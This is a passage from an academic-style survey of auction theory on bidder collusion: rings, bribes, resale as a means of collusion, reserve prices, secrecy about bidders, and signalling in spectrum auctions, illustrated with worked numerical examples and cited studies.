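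Payments in this model come after the sale, because real rings often have to fund them from the proceeds. Zhang cites a North Carolina electrical contractor that won a rigged contract in July 1979 and paid the other conspirators in May 1980, after receiving the final payment for its work.

Whether members keep to the agreement depends on the discount factor, which is what a unit of profit at the next sale is worth today. Suppose two members with uniform values use the simple knockout, each bidding a third of her value. A member is most tempted to cheat when her value is close to 1 and she loses the knockout to someone whose value is barely higher. By cheating she can get the item for almost nothing, a gain of nearly 1, but she gives up a payment of about 1/3, so her net gain is about 2/3. She then loses an average of 1/6 at every future sale. If the discount factor is 0.8, those losses are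 worth 2/3 today, so members will not cheat if their discount factor is at least 0.8.

Zhang identifies two thresholds of patience for the best agreement of this type. If members' patience is above the higher threshold, the ring does as well as if its agreement were fully enforceable. If it is below the lower one, the ring gains nothing because it cannot sustain any payments or any winning bid below the second-highest value. Between the two, more patient members can sustain lower bids and larger payments.

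Outsiders make cheating harder to punish because a designated bidder who loses may not know whether an outsider beat her or another member cheated. Marshall and Marx explain that the ring must then sometimes punish its members even when nobody has cheated, giving up part of its gain each time. If the seller announces the winner, members who are patient enough can avoid this.

A ring that cannot make payments may take turns instead. With two uniform bidders, each gets the item at every other sale and makes an average profit of 1/4 per sale, the same as with identical bids. The waste is also the same, because under both schemes the item may go to the member who values it less.

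Better schemes use the history of wins in place of money. Hendricks and colleagues describe a model by Athey and Bagwell in which two firms compete repeatedly for contracts, and each firm's costs are either high or low for each contract. The firms tell each other their costs. If only one has low costs, it takes the contract, and the other gets preference later when their costs are equal. This preference wastes nothing, because either firm would then do the work at the same cost. Sufficiently patient firms can earn as much as they could with side payments.

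In a 2003 model by Aoyagi, values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so exact ties essentially never happen and favours reduce the ring's total gain. The ring does better than it would with simple rotation but doesn't achieve the full gain.

Both schemes require members to communicate before each sale. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn proved that a ring falls substantially short of the full gain if its members can neither talk nor pay each other and the seller announces only who won. Such a ring can still do better than rotation by making recent winners less likely to win again.

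Tacit collusion may even leave bidders open to exploitation by the seller. Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung (2002), in *Mechanism Design with Tacit Collusion*, observe that theorists often assume enforceable agreements between bidders as a shortcut for an unspecified repeated relationship. They model a seller who sets the rules once for an endless series of sales. She charges every bidder a fee and cancels the sale if anyone refuses to pay. If everyone pays, the bidders hold an auction and keep the proceeds among themselves, while the seller keeps only the fees.

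Patient bidders who collude without communicating do best to keep paying the seller's fee. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives a fee of about 0.32 each, so the seller collects 95 per cent of the item's average value to the bidder who values it more. Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung argue that a seller cannot exploit bidders in this way if they communicate.

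### A bribe before a single auction

Bidders who meet only once cannot trade future favours and may have no ring centre, but one bidder can still pay another to stay away. Eső and Schummer (2002), in *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions*, analyse this arrangement for two bidders who know only their own values. One bidder may offer a bribe before the auction, and if the other accepts, he commits to bid zero. Eső and Schummer consider such a deal relatively easy to enforce, because the briber can often check whether the other bidder takes part and no payment is due after the sale.

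The briber's difficulty is that her offer reveals something about her value. With uniform values, Eső and Schummer find an equilibrium in which a bidder with value v offers v/2 if v is below 2/3, and 1/3 if it is higher. A recipient offered 0.2 can infer that her value is 0.4. If he refused and competed, he would earn his own value minus 0.4, so he accepts if his value is below 0.6.

A briber with a value of 0.4 has no reason to bluff. If she offers 0.2, the other bidder accepts with probability 0.6 and she keeps the remaining 0.2, so she expects 0.12. If she offers 0.25, as though her value were 0.5, he accepts with probability 0.75, but she keeps 0.15 and expects 0.1125. An offer of 0.15 also gives her an expected 0.1125. Without a bribe, she would expect 0.08.

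Bribery sometimes gives the item to the bidder who values it less. If the recipient's value is 0.5, he accepts the offer of 0.2, and the briber gets the item even though he values it more. The largest offer, 1/3, is enough to buy off any recipient, even one who values the item more than the briber does. Overall, the bidder with the lower value gets the item in one sale out of six.

The seller's average revenue falls from 0.333 to 0.074. Most of the bidders' gain goes to the recipient, whose average profit doubles from 0.167 to 0.333, while the briber's rises only to 0.241. *Bribing in second-price auctions* (2015) describes equilibria that favour the recipient even more. In these equilibria, any bribe the briber offers equals her value minus what she would have earned by competing, so she is no better off when the recipient accepts.

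Eső and Schummer also consider a bribe of fixed size, such as one bidder handing the other his car keys and asking him to leave town. If the bribe is worth 0.2 and values are uniformly distributed, bidders with values above about 0.24 offer it, and recipients with values below about 0.79 accept.

There is also an equilibrium without bribes, but it requires the recipient to treat an unexpected offer as a sign that the briber's value is very low. That is implausible, because a briber who values the item at less than the bribe would lose money if the recipient accepted. The published version, *Bribing and Signaling in the Second-Price Auction*, concludes that the only robust equilibria involve bribing, whether the bribe's size is fixed or chosen by the briber.

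## Resale after the auction as a way to collude

To offer a bribe, one bidder has to approach another before the sale. If the winner can resell the item, bidders can profit at the seller's expense without contacting each other beforehand. One bidder wins at a low price, then resells the item to a bidder who values it more.

### Value bidding is no longer dominant

Value bidding is still an equilibrium of an English or second-price auction with resale. If everyone bids her value, the bidder who values the item most wins it, and nobody has a reason to trade. Suppose Ben values the item at 80 but bids 110 to resell it to Ann, who values it at 100. He has to pay her bid of 100, and she will not pay him more than that. Ann cannot gain by dropping out early either. If she stops at 70, Ben wins, assumes that she values the item at 70, and has no reason to offer it to her.

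Hafalir and Krishna (2008), in *Asymmetric Auctions with Resale*, show that value bidding is nevertheless not dominant, because a losing bidder can get a better resale offer by dropping out earlier. Suppose only Ben and Cara are bidding. Ben values the item at 80 and Cara values it at 60, but she stays in until 90. If Ben stays in until 80, Cara buys at 80, infers that this is his value, and asks him for 80, so he gains nothing. If he drops out at 70, she buys at 70, infers that his value is 70, and asks him for 70, so he gains 10.

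Hafalir and Krishna also prove that value bidding is the only equilibrium that holds whatever the distributions of bidders' values. The auction has many other equilibria, but they depend on what bidders believe about each other's values, and some are very good for the bidders.

### A speculator with no use for the item

The simplest case has one ordinary bidder and one speculator, a bidder known to have no use for the item. Without resale, the speculator would not bid. *Speculation in Standard Auctions with Resale* (Garratt and Tröger, 2006) shows that with resale, the speculator can win an English auction and make a profit. For every threshold the bidders might expect, there is an equilibrium in which the ordinary bidder drops out at once and waits for a resale offer if her value is below the threshold, and bids up to her value if it is above.

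Suppose the ordinary bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.8, and delay reduces the value of any resale profit by 10 per cent. The speculator stays in until the price reaches 0.44. If the ordinary bidder drops out at zero, the speculator gets the item for nothing and offers it to her for 0.4, the most profitable price when her value is between 0 and 0.8. She accepts half the time.

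A bidder who values the item at 0.6 would make 0.16 by outbidding the speculator. Waiting to buy at resale would earn her 0.2, which is worth 0.18 to her now, so she waits. A bidder who values the item at 0.9 would make 0.46 by outbidding and 0.45 by waiting, so she bids. A bidder with a low value would not gain by dropping out at 0.2 instead of zero, because the speculator would infer from the unexpected bid that she values the item at 0.8 and would ask for that much.

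The speculator's profit averages 0.144 in this example and comes at the ordinary bidder's expense. The seller also gains, receiving 0.088 on average, whereas a lone bidder would have paid nothing. Garratt and Tröger find that with several ordinary bidders, speculation raises the seller's revenue in equilibria where the speculator seldom wins and lowers it in those where she usually wins.

The speculator makes no profit in a first-price auction. Suppose there is no discounting and one ordinary bidder, whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, this bidder offers a quarter of her value, so a speculator who bids 0.2 wins if that value is below 0.8. The speculator then asks 0.4 and sells half the time, so the average resale income is 0.2, the same as the price paid at auction. Garratt and Tröger show that this equilibrium is essentially unique, whereas the English auction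 has a continuum of equilibria.

Deng (2023), in *Speculation in Procurement Auctions*, finds a similar contrast when a speculator buys up items from potential sellers before a buyer holds an auction for them. The speculator always makes an expected profit if the auction is second-price but may lose money if it is first-price.

### Bidders who take turns as the reseller

*Collusion via Resale*, by Garratt and colleagues, shows how bidders who all want the item can share the profit that a speculator would keep for herself. The model allows any number of bidders, whose values may come from different distributions. Everyone expects the same member of the group to be the designated bidder and expects the same threshold, t*. The auction then goes as follows.

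1. Any bidder whose value is above t* bids her value, whether or not she is the designated bidder.
2. The others drop out at the start if their values are below t*.
3. If the designated bidder's value is below t*, she stays in just long enough that a rival with a value of exactly t* would gain nothing by outbidding her instead of waiting for resale.
4. If she wins at a price of zero, she either keeps the item or offers it to the others on whatever terms maximise her own expected profit. With one other bidder, this means a take-it-or-leave-it price. With several, it means an auction with rules of her choosing.

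Each step in this form of collusion is in the bidder's own interest if she expects the others to do their part. Nobody reports a value, promises to stay out of the auction or agrees on a resale price beforehand.

Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is no discounting, and t* = 0.9. A designated bidder who wins at a price of zero knows only that the other bidder's value is below 0.9, so her best resale price is halfway between her own value and 0.9. If she values the item at 0.3, she asks 0.6. During the auction, she would have stayed in until the price reached 0.675.

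If the other bidder's value is 0.6 and he drops out at zero, he will buy the item from the designated bidder only if her value is below 0.3, and his expected profit is 0.0225. Outbidding her would cost him 0.675, so he would lose 0.075 if he kept the item. If he tried to resell it to her at 0.75, the best price he could ask, he would lose 0.05 on average.

A bidder with a value below t* prefers to wait for resale rather than outbid the designated bidder. A bidder with a value of exactly t* is indifferent between the two. If his value were 0.1 lower, his profit from outbidding her and keeping the item would fall by the full 0.1, but his expected profit from waiting would fall by less, because he does not always end up buying.

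The arrangement favours the designated bidder, so the role has to rotate. Garratt and colleagues suppose that after learning their values, but before the auction, the bidders all see a random signal that is equally likely to point to each of them. Economists call such a signal a sunspot, because it affects behaviour only through what people expect of each other. For two bidders, a coin toss would do. Bidders are not bound to follow the signal, but a bidder who expects the others to follow it does best to follow it too.

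The table gives expected profits in the example for bidders with different values.

| Bidder's value | As designated bidder | As the other bidder | Average of the two roles | In competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.101 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.5625 | 0.0225 | 0.2925 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2025 | 0.50625 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.2975 | 0.601 | 0.5 |

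If the coin toss designates a bidder with a value of 0.9, she gets the item for nothing whenever the other's value is lower, which happens 90 per cent of the time, so her expected profit is 0.81. If the toss designates the other bidder, she waits for resale. When the other's value is below 0.9, the resale price she faces is on average 0.225 below her value, so her expected profit is 0.9 × 0.225, or 0.2025. Her average over the two outcomes of the toss is 0.50625, which is 25 per cent more than the 0.405 she would expect in competition.

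Every bidder gains at least about 0.101, whatever her value. Even a bidder with no use for the item gains that much, because she can act as a speculator when the coin toss selects her.

The proportional gain is larger with more bidders, because competition leaves each of them less profit. Garratt and colleagues calculate that, for a value of 0.9 and the same threshold, expected profit rises from 0.118 to 0.190 with five bidders, a gain of 61 per cent, and from 0.035 to 0.063 with ten bidders, a gain of 80 per cent.

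In the two-bidder example, colluding through resale cuts the seller's average revenue from 0.333 to 0.070 and raises each bidder's average profit from 0.167 to 0.283. Each bidder would average 0.25 in McAfee and McMillan's weak cartel and 0.333 in their strong cartel, so resale takes the bidders about 40 per cent of the way from the weak cartel's profit to the strong cartel's, without an agreement about bids or payments.

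### What the bidders still need

In a 2008 draft, Garratt and colleagues compare their scheme with four obstacles to collusion that McAfee and McMillan had listed: dividing the gain, enforcing the agreement, keeping out new entrants and withstanding countermeasures by the seller. The random signal deals with dividing the gain. There is no agreement to enforce, which they argue also makes entry less damaging. They also show that the reseller need not have all the bargaining power. For example, the equilibria exist in a two-bidder auction if a random draw decides whether the winner or the loser names the resale price.

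Resale also makes it more plausible that bidders would hold back. Without resale, a bidder who drops out below her value is using a dominated strategy, since staying in could never hurt her and might help. But if the item can be resold, she may miss a good offer by staying in. Garratt and colleagues prove that the strategies in their equilibria are not dominated, with a minor exception for bidders whose value is zero.

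The theory's weak point is that it doesn't explain how strangers would coordinate to collude through resale. They would all have to expect the same threshold and interpret the same signal in the same way. By contrast, value bidding remains an equilibrium that bidders can play without knowing anything about each other. Experiments on resale, discussed later, bear on this coordination problem.

The open format of an English auction helps the scheme when rivals' values come from different distributions. These rivals expect different profits from resale, so the designated bidder must be willing to bid higher against some than against others. She can do this in an English auction because she sees which rivals are still bidding. She lacks that information in a sealed-bid second-price auction with three or more bidders, so the scheme works there only in special cases, such as when all her rivals'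 values come from the same distribution.

Bidders could also collude without a threshold. If they all expect the designated bidder to outbid everyone, the others always drop out. Garratt and colleagues doubt that this would last. A regulator would become suspicious if the item always sold for nothing, and rivals would not believe that the designated bidder could keep bidding if they knew her budget was limited.

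### How high the threshold can go

Garratt and colleagues prove that every bidder gains, whatever her value, if the threshold t* is low enough. This holds for any number of bidders, for unequal bidders and for any discount factor above zero. When values are uniformly distributed, every threshold benefits all bidders. Other smooth distributions are almost uniform over a short enough range, so a low enough threshold benefits all bidders there too.

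A low threshold may not be worth much, however. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, the smallest gain is t*²/8, which is 0.101 when t* is 0.9 but only 0.00125 when t* is 0.1, because the arrangement then lowers the price only when a bidder's value is below 0.1.

A high threshold can leave some bidders worse off. In one version of an example by Garratt and colleagues, nine tenths of values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the rest between 0.1 and 1. The average value is 0.1, so a bidder who values the item at 1 can expect a profit of 0.9 by competing.

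With t* = 1, she gets the item free if she is the designated bidder. If she isn't, she must buy it from a reseller who is holding out for a rare high-value buyer and asks 0.55 on average. Her expected profit is 1 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, an average of 0.725, and she would rather compete.

Similar arrangements without resale also hurt bidders with high values. A designated bidder can still stay in up to t* while others with values below t* drop out, but those who drop out get nothing. Suppose all values come from the same distribution and its density falls throughout, so that low values are more common than high ones. Garratt and colleagues prove that, however the bidders rotate the role of designated bidder, at least one of them would be worse off than in competition if she had the highest possible value.

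In an example with two bidders, each bidder's value is below x with probability √x. This is the distribution for which a quarter of bidders would refuse to join a weak cartel. A bidder with a value of 1 expects a profit of 0.667 from competing, but only 0.5 with t* = 1 and no resale. With resale, she can also buy the item when she loses the coin toss, at an average price of 0.64, which raises her expected profit to 0.68.

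### Reserve prices and bans on resale

A reserve price makes collusion through resale less profitable but does not necessarily stop it. The designated bidder must pay the reserve price, so she stays out if her value is too low for her to recover the money. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, t* = 0.9 and a reserve price of 0.3, she bids if her value is above about 0.14. If it is between 0.14 and 0.3, she pays more than the item is worth to her and counts on reselling it.

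If values are uniformly distributed, two bidders can still find an arrangement that benefits everyone whose value is above the reserve price, for any reserve price below 1. Four or more bidders can do so when the reserve price is 0.5, the best reserve price for the seller if bidders bid their values. Garratt and colleagues note that without resale, bidding one's value is the only equilibrium when the reserve price is positive and there are at least three bidders whose values have the same range.

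The seller can keep out a pure speculator more easily. In the earlier case with one ordinary bidder and uniform values, the speculator's resale income averages at most 0.25, so a reserve price above that makes speculation unprofitable.

Banning resale may be impractical. The British government restricted trade in the mobile phone licences it auctioned in 2000, but Hafalir and Krishna describe how companies got round the restriction by buying and selling each other. TIW, a Canadian firm, won the most valuable licence for more than £4 billion, and the telecommunications company Hutchison then bought TIW. Hutchison already owned a small stake in TIW and had helped to fund its bid, so it evidently had the purchase in mind before the auction.

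### Why the item may end up in the wrong hands

The designated bidder does not know what the item is worth to the others, so she asks for more than it is worth to her and sometimes fails to sell. If she values it at 0.3 and asks 0.6, a rival who values it at 0.5 will not buy, although both would gain from a sale at 0.4. In the example with t* = 0.9, the item ends up with the bidder who values it less in about 20 per cent of sales.

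The average loss is small, about 0.030 when the item is worth 0.667 on average to the bidder who values it more. Identical bids by a weak cartel would waste 0.167. Still, the seller loses 0.263 and the bidders together gain only 0.233. In an explicit ring with an efficient knockout, the bidders gain everything the seller loses.

If colluding bidders don't communicate before the sale, some misallocation may be unavoidable. In *Inefficiency of Collusion at English Auctions*, Lopomo, Marshall and Marx (2005) study collusion without communication before the auction and with side payments that always sum to zero. They prove that any such scheme that raises the members' expected profits must sometimes misallocate the item, either among the members or between them and outsiders. This result does not apply to the knockouts held before the sale, because members report their values first.

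Lopomo, Marshall and Marx observe that American antitrust authorities have concentrated their enforcement on sealed-bid procurement. They suggest that one justification might be the belief that collusion at ascending auctions only moves money from sellers to bidders. That justification is weaker if collusion also causes the item to go to the wrong bidder.

### When resale helps the seller

Resale can also correct the outcome when an auction item doesn't go to the bidder who values it most. In a first-price auction, a weak bidder, whose values tend to be low, bids a larger fraction of her value than a strong bidder, whose values tend to be high. She therefore sometimes wins an item that the strong bidder values more, and both gain if she sells it to him.

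Hafalir and Krishna study a first-price auction with two such bidders. The winner may then offer to sell the item to the loser at a price the winner sets. Suppose the strong bidder's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the weak bidder's between 0 and 0.5. In equilibrium, the strong bidder bids three eighths of his value and the weak bidder bids three quarters of hers. If she values the item at 0.4, she bids 0.3. If she wins, she knows that his value is below 0.8, and she offers to sell him the item for 0.6.

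Although their values differ, the two bidders' bids have the same distribution. Suppose each considers bidding slightly more than 0.3. If the weak bidder wins as a result, she can resell to the strong bidder for 0.6 and make about 0.3. If the strong bidder wins as a result, he pays the seller about 0.3 instead of paying the weak bidder 0.6, and so saves about 0.3. Both gain the same amount from winning, so they compete equally hard.

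*Revenue and efficiency effects of resale in first-price auctions* (Hafalir and Krishna, 2009) compares first-price auctions with and without resale. The formulas in the two papers give the following averages for this pair of bidders.

| Auction | Seller's revenue | Value lost because the wrong bidder has the item |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, value bidding | 0.208 | 0 |
| First-price, no resale | 0.230 | 0.0102 |
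| First-price, with resale | 0.250 | 0.0104 |

Resale raises the seller's revenue here because the weak bidder bids for the resale profit as well as for the item. If the strong bidder's highest possible value is more than three times hers, she bids above her own value. Hafalir and Krishna find that resale raises first-price revenue in all three families of distributions where the bids without resale have known formulas, and they conjecture that it always does.

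However, resale does not make this auction more efficient. It corrects some mistakes in who wins the auction, but the prospect of resale makes the weak bidder win more often, and she does not always manage to sell. Hafalir and Krishna give an example in which resale lowers efficiency.

With resale, the first-price auction also raises at least as much revenue as the second-price auction for a broad class of distributions, provided that bidders in the second-price auction bid their values. Without resale, either format can raise more revenue. If bidders in the second-price auction instead use a threshold to collude, the seller earns even less in that format.

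The comparison has limits. In *First-Price and Second-Price Auctions with Resale*, Lebrun (2006) finds that the second-price auction with two bidders has infinitely many equilibria, while the first-price auction has only one. Garratt and colleagues report that the ranking need not hold in some of the equilibria Lebrun studies, where bidders may randomise. With more than two bidders, strong and weak bidders no longer win equally often.

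If the seller publishes the losing bid in a first-price auction, the winner can work out what the item is worth to the loser and set the resale price accordingly. Bidders would then bid less to make the item seem worth less to them, and Hafalir and Krishna note that no equilibrium remains in which higher values consistently lead to higher bids.

Khurana's *Symmetric auctions with resale* (2024) studies resale between bidders who are alike. The auction gives the item to the right bidder, but bidders still have a reason to trade afterward because a delay before resale reduces their values. If the seller reveals all the bids, first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same revenue for a range of splits of bargaining power between reseller and buyer.

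### Auctions designed to allow for resale

A seller who can choose any rules may deliberately favour weak bidders. In Myerson's 1981 optimal auction, the item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), if this is above zero. In the last example, the strong bidder's virtual value is 2v − 1 and the weak bidder's is 2v − 0.5. The weak bidder therefore wins unless the strong bidder's value exceeds hers by at least 0.25. This handicap makes the strong bidder pay more when he wins.

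Resale could undo the handicap, because a weak bidder who wins can sell to a strong one who values the item more. Resale can never give the seller more than Myerson's auction does, but Zheng showed in 2002 that under certain conditions the seller gets just as much. Garratt and Tröger explain that in Zheng's model each owner sells on the terms best for her, knowing that the next owner will do the same, and the item still ends up with the bidder the first seller wanted to have it.

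This can work because a reseller also holds out for a high price. Suppose the seller favors the weak bidder even more, so that a weak bidder with a value of 0.4 wins whenever the strong bidder's value is below 0.9. Her best resale price is then 0.65, halfway between 0.4 and 0.9. The strong bidder ends up with the item only if his value is at least 0.25 above hers, just as in Myerson's auction.

The conditions hold when all bidders' values come from the same distribution, and in some other cases that Mylovanov and Tröger characterised in 2009. But Zheng's result shows only that the seller can achieve the best outcome in one equilibrium, and there may be others. Garratt and Tröger describe another that Zheng constructed in an earlier paper, for an optimal auction with two bidders. If one bidder's value is high enough, she bids so much that she is sure to win, and otherwise she stays out. The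 other bidder never bids more than the reserve price, and the seller earns less than without resale.

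## Reserve prices, secrecy and other changes to ordinary auctions

A seller who suspects a ring can fight it within an ordinary auction. Her simplest response is to raise the reserve price, which even a ring of all the bidders must pay to win. Graham and Marshall report that auctioneers do this and set higher reserves for larger rings.

### The best reserve price against a ring

Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller. If the bidders compete, her best reserve price is 1/2. A quarter of the time, both values fall below it and the item stays unsold. Half the time, only one value is above it and the seller receives 1/2. In the remaining quarter, both values are above it and the price averages 2/3. Her average revenue is 5/12, or 0.417.

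If the two bidders form a ring, they act as one buyer whose value is the higher of the two. That value is below the reserve price r with probability r², so the seller earns r(1 − r²) on average. Her average revenue is highest when r is about 0.577, where she earns 0.385. If she left the reserve at 1/2, she would earn 0.375.

The higher reserve price is wasteful because the item goes unsold in 33 per cent of sales instead of 25 per cent. The seller gains 0.010 and the ring loses 0.055, for a net loss of 0.045.

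When a ring includes all K bidders and their values are uniform, the best reserve price is (1/(K + 1))^(1/K), and the item goes unsold with probability 1/(K + 1). If the bidders compete instead, the best reserve price is 1/2, however many there are.

| Bidders | Revenue from competitors, reserve 1/2 | Revenue from a ring, reserve 1/2 | Best reserve against the ring | Revenue at that reserve | Unsold at that reserve |
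|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.577 | 0.385 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.484 | 0.699 | 0.582 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.500 | 0.787 | 0.715 | 9% |

Adjusting the reserve price recovers very little of the seller's loss to a ring of two, but about two thirds of the loss to a ring of ten. Graham and Marshall prove that when some bidders are outside the ring, the best reserve price rises with the ring's size. With three bidders and uniform values, it is 0.5 if they all compete, 0.558 against a ring of two and 0.630 against a ring of three.

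A seller who expects a ring and raises the reserve price can leave the bidders worse off than if they could not collude. In the two-bidder example, each ring member expects 0.077 at the higher reserve price, compared with 0.083 from competing at a reserve price of 1/2. Everyone, including the seller, would gain if the bidders could credibly promise to compete. They can't, because at any given reserve price they do better by colluding. With uniform values, rings of three or four bidders are also worse off, but a ring of five does slightly better at the higher reserve price than its members would by competing at 1/2.

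When every bidder belongs to the ring, the reserve price is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It works only if the seller is prepared to keep the item. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, observes that government officials often resist serious reserve prices because an unsold licence looks like a failure. Switzerland sold four mobile phone licences in November 2000 and allowed bidders to make joint-bidding agreements at the last minute. In the week before the sale, the field shrank from nine bidders to four. Each could win only one licence, so they paid the reserve price. Per person, this was a thirtieth of what similar licences had raised in Britain and Germany.

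Klemperer adds that a low reserve price can encourage collusion. Strong bidders in an ascending auction can either push the price up until weaker rivals leave or tacitly agree to stop early, and stopping early is more attractive when the price is still very low.

### Phantom bids

At an English auction, the auctioneer can also wait to see where the bidding stops and then invent a higher bid if she thinks the leading bidder will go further. Graham and Marshall report that the trade calls this lift-lining.

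Suppose a ring of two sends one bidder against a single outsider, and all values are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. If the bidding stops at 0.3, there is a 68 per cent chance that the remaining bidder represents the ring, whose highest value tends to be larger than an outsider's. In that case the auctioneer does best to invent bids up to 0.557. If the bidding stops above 0.547, she does best to accept the price.

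A ring can defeat this tactic with the sham bids in its English knockout, because the auctioneer then learns nothing from where the bidding stops. Graham and Marshall show that the auctioneer can then do no better than set a fixed reserve price, as in a second-price auction.

Phantom bids are also deceptive. The winner pays more because of a bid that nobody made, and an auctioneer who uses phantom bids against a ring can also use them against honest bidders. If the real bidder has already reached her limit when the auctioneer invents a higher bid, the item goes unsold.

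### Hiding who is bidding

A reserve price reduces a ring's gain but does not break up the ring. A seller may be able to break it up by making it easier for members to cheat each other. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (2009), show that her ability to do so depends on what she reveals about the bidders before and during the auction.

Secrecy does not help against a ring that can collect payments from its members before the sale, because the ring needs no information from the auction. But in many prosecuted rings only the winner paid, and such a ring has to know who won.

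When Ann and Ben collude against Cara under Graham and Marshall's knockout, Ann buys for 60 and owes the ring centre 20. If she can register a second bidder under a name the ring does not recognise, she can buy through that bidder and keep the 20.

Ben can also cheat by reporting a huge value to the centre, which then names him as the sole bidder and tells Ann to stay away. His stand-in buys the item for 60 and pays the ring nothing. Every member is tempted to do the same, so the ring can no longer find out who values the item most.

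The seller's registration policy determines whether a ring can detect a member's stand-in. If she announces who is behind each bidder number, the ring spots the stand-in before the sale, but it can't if she announces nothing. If she publishes the numbers without the names, a ring of all three bidders expects to see three numbers, and its members can agree to compete if a fourth appears. A ring that faces outsiders can't use this test unless the outsiders credibly identify themselves, because an unclaimed number might belong to an outsider or to a cheating member.

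However, an ascending auction that shows which bidder numbers are still active gives the ring another way to catch cheats. Ann tells Ben her number, and Ben keeps bidding, up to his value of 80, while any number the ring doesn't recognise is active. If Ann is honest, Cara drops out at 60, Ben drops out right after her, and Ann pays 60. If Ann uses a stand-in, Ben bids against the stand-in up to 80, so Ann saves nothing. Ben can't respond this way in a sealed-bid auction.

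The table shows when a ring that collects money only from winners can end all competition among its members.

| Auction | Names published | Numbers published without names | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending, bidder numbers visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ascending, bidder numbers hidden | Yes | Only if it is all-inclusive or all outsiders credibly identify themselves | No |
| Second-price | Yes | Only if it is all-inclusive or all outsiders credibly identify themselves | No |

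Marshall and Marx therefore advise sellers to limit what they reveal about registered bidders and to hide bidder numbers during an ascending auction. A seller who can keep registration secret but cannot hide the current leader may do better with a second-price auction. "No" in the table means that the ring cannot capture the whole collusive gain, though it may still gain something.

The advice suits rings that form for a single sale or whose membership changes between sales. Marshall and Marx do not expect secrecy to be very effective against large industrial cartels, whose members deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a cheater elsewhere.

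Secrecy can also fail in practice. At the first spectrum auction held by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), bidders worked out who was behind each bidder number by watching who entered and left the bidding booths. Loose registration is another risk. Russian oil and gas lease auctions required at least two registered bidders, and many of those with exactly two ended after one bid. Marshall and Marx suspect that the second bidder was often the first under another name.

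### What secrecy costs

The less a seller publishes, the easier it is for a dishonest auctioneer to favour a bidder. Marshall and Marx think that computerised bidding reduces this risk, and that publishing results after the sale may be enough to keep the process honest. They also acknowledge that secrecy can make an auction less efficient. A phone company may value a licence more if it knows which companies are buying the neighbouring ones, because their choice of technology affects roaming and the price of handsets.

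Publishing the results later can also be harmful. In *Mediated Collusion*, Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) study first-price procurement auctions in which an intermediary privately recommends a bid to each firm and can penalise firms that disobey. Suppose two firms have no costs, the buyer will pay at most 100, and the penalty is 40. If the buyer publishes only the winning bid, the ring can sustain a price of 80. Each firm has an equal chance of winning, so it expects to earn 40. A firm that undercuts slightly earns almost 80 but loses 40 to the penalty, leaving it with just under 40.

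If the buyer publishes all the bids, the average price can rise above 80. The intermediary varies its recommendations at random, so a firm tempted to undercut does not know how low it must bid, and the published bids would reveal that it undercut even if it lost. A buyer facing such a ring would do better to publish only the winning bid, though outsiders would find it harder to check how she ran the sale.

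### Signals and threats when several items are for sale

Rings that cannot make side payments can collude more easily when the seller offers several items at once, because members can divide the items instead of money. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk (2001), in *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities*, give an example based on a theory by Brusco and Lopomo. Emma values item A at 38 and item B at 8, while Finn values A at 36 and B at 29. If they compete, Emma buys A for 36 and Finn buys B for 8.

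Suppose instead that Emma and Finn each start by bidding on the item they like best. Both bid on A until the price reaches 8. Finn can now make 28 by taking B for 1, whereas bidding 9 for A would earn him at most 27, so he switches to B. Emma takes this as a signal and leaves B alone. Both keep to this division because they fear that any further bid would restart full competition, so the seller receives 9 instead of 44.

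Real bidders have found quicker ways to communicate. Klemperer describes a German sale of ten blocks of spectrum in 1999, in which each new bid had to exceed the last by at least 10 per cent. Mannesmann opened at 18.18 million marks per megahertz for blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million for blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10 per cent to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. Its rival T-Mobil took these bids as an offer to split the spectrum, bid 20 million for the first five blocks and did not bid on the others. The sale ended after two rounds.

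Bidders can also make threats. The clearest example in Cramton and Schwartz (1999), *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, comes from an American sale of 1,479 licences in 1996 and 1997. US West and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading with $287,000. The last three digits matched Rochester's market number. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to regain the lead, but it kept bidding for Rochester. In round 64, US West bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading with $56,000. McLeod retook the lead with $69,000 and gave up on Rochester, which went to US West for $1,059,000. The threats cost US West nothing because McLeod outbid it both times.

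Cramton and Schwartz found that six of the 153 bidders regularly used such bids. These six won 476 licences, covering about 40 per cent of the spectrum by population. On the two blocks open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for other bidders. They still paid less when Cramton and Schwartz controlled for differences between markets.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to signalling. Prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that bidders defended with threats. Cramton and Schwartz argue that this comparison misses most of the effect, because bidders make threats where competition is fiercest, and the possibility of a threat may keep rivals away from other licences. Their argument is plausible, but the six bidders may also have had other advantages.

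### Removing the means of signalling

Klemperer recommends forcing bidders to use round numbers, fixing the size of bid increases and keeping bids anonymous. He would also combine small lots into larger ones, which are harder to divide between bidders. The FCC has adopted some of these measures. Bajari and Yeo (2008) explain in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* that the agency began offering bidders a short menu of permitted bids, typically nine, which made it impossible to hide a market number in a bid's last digits.

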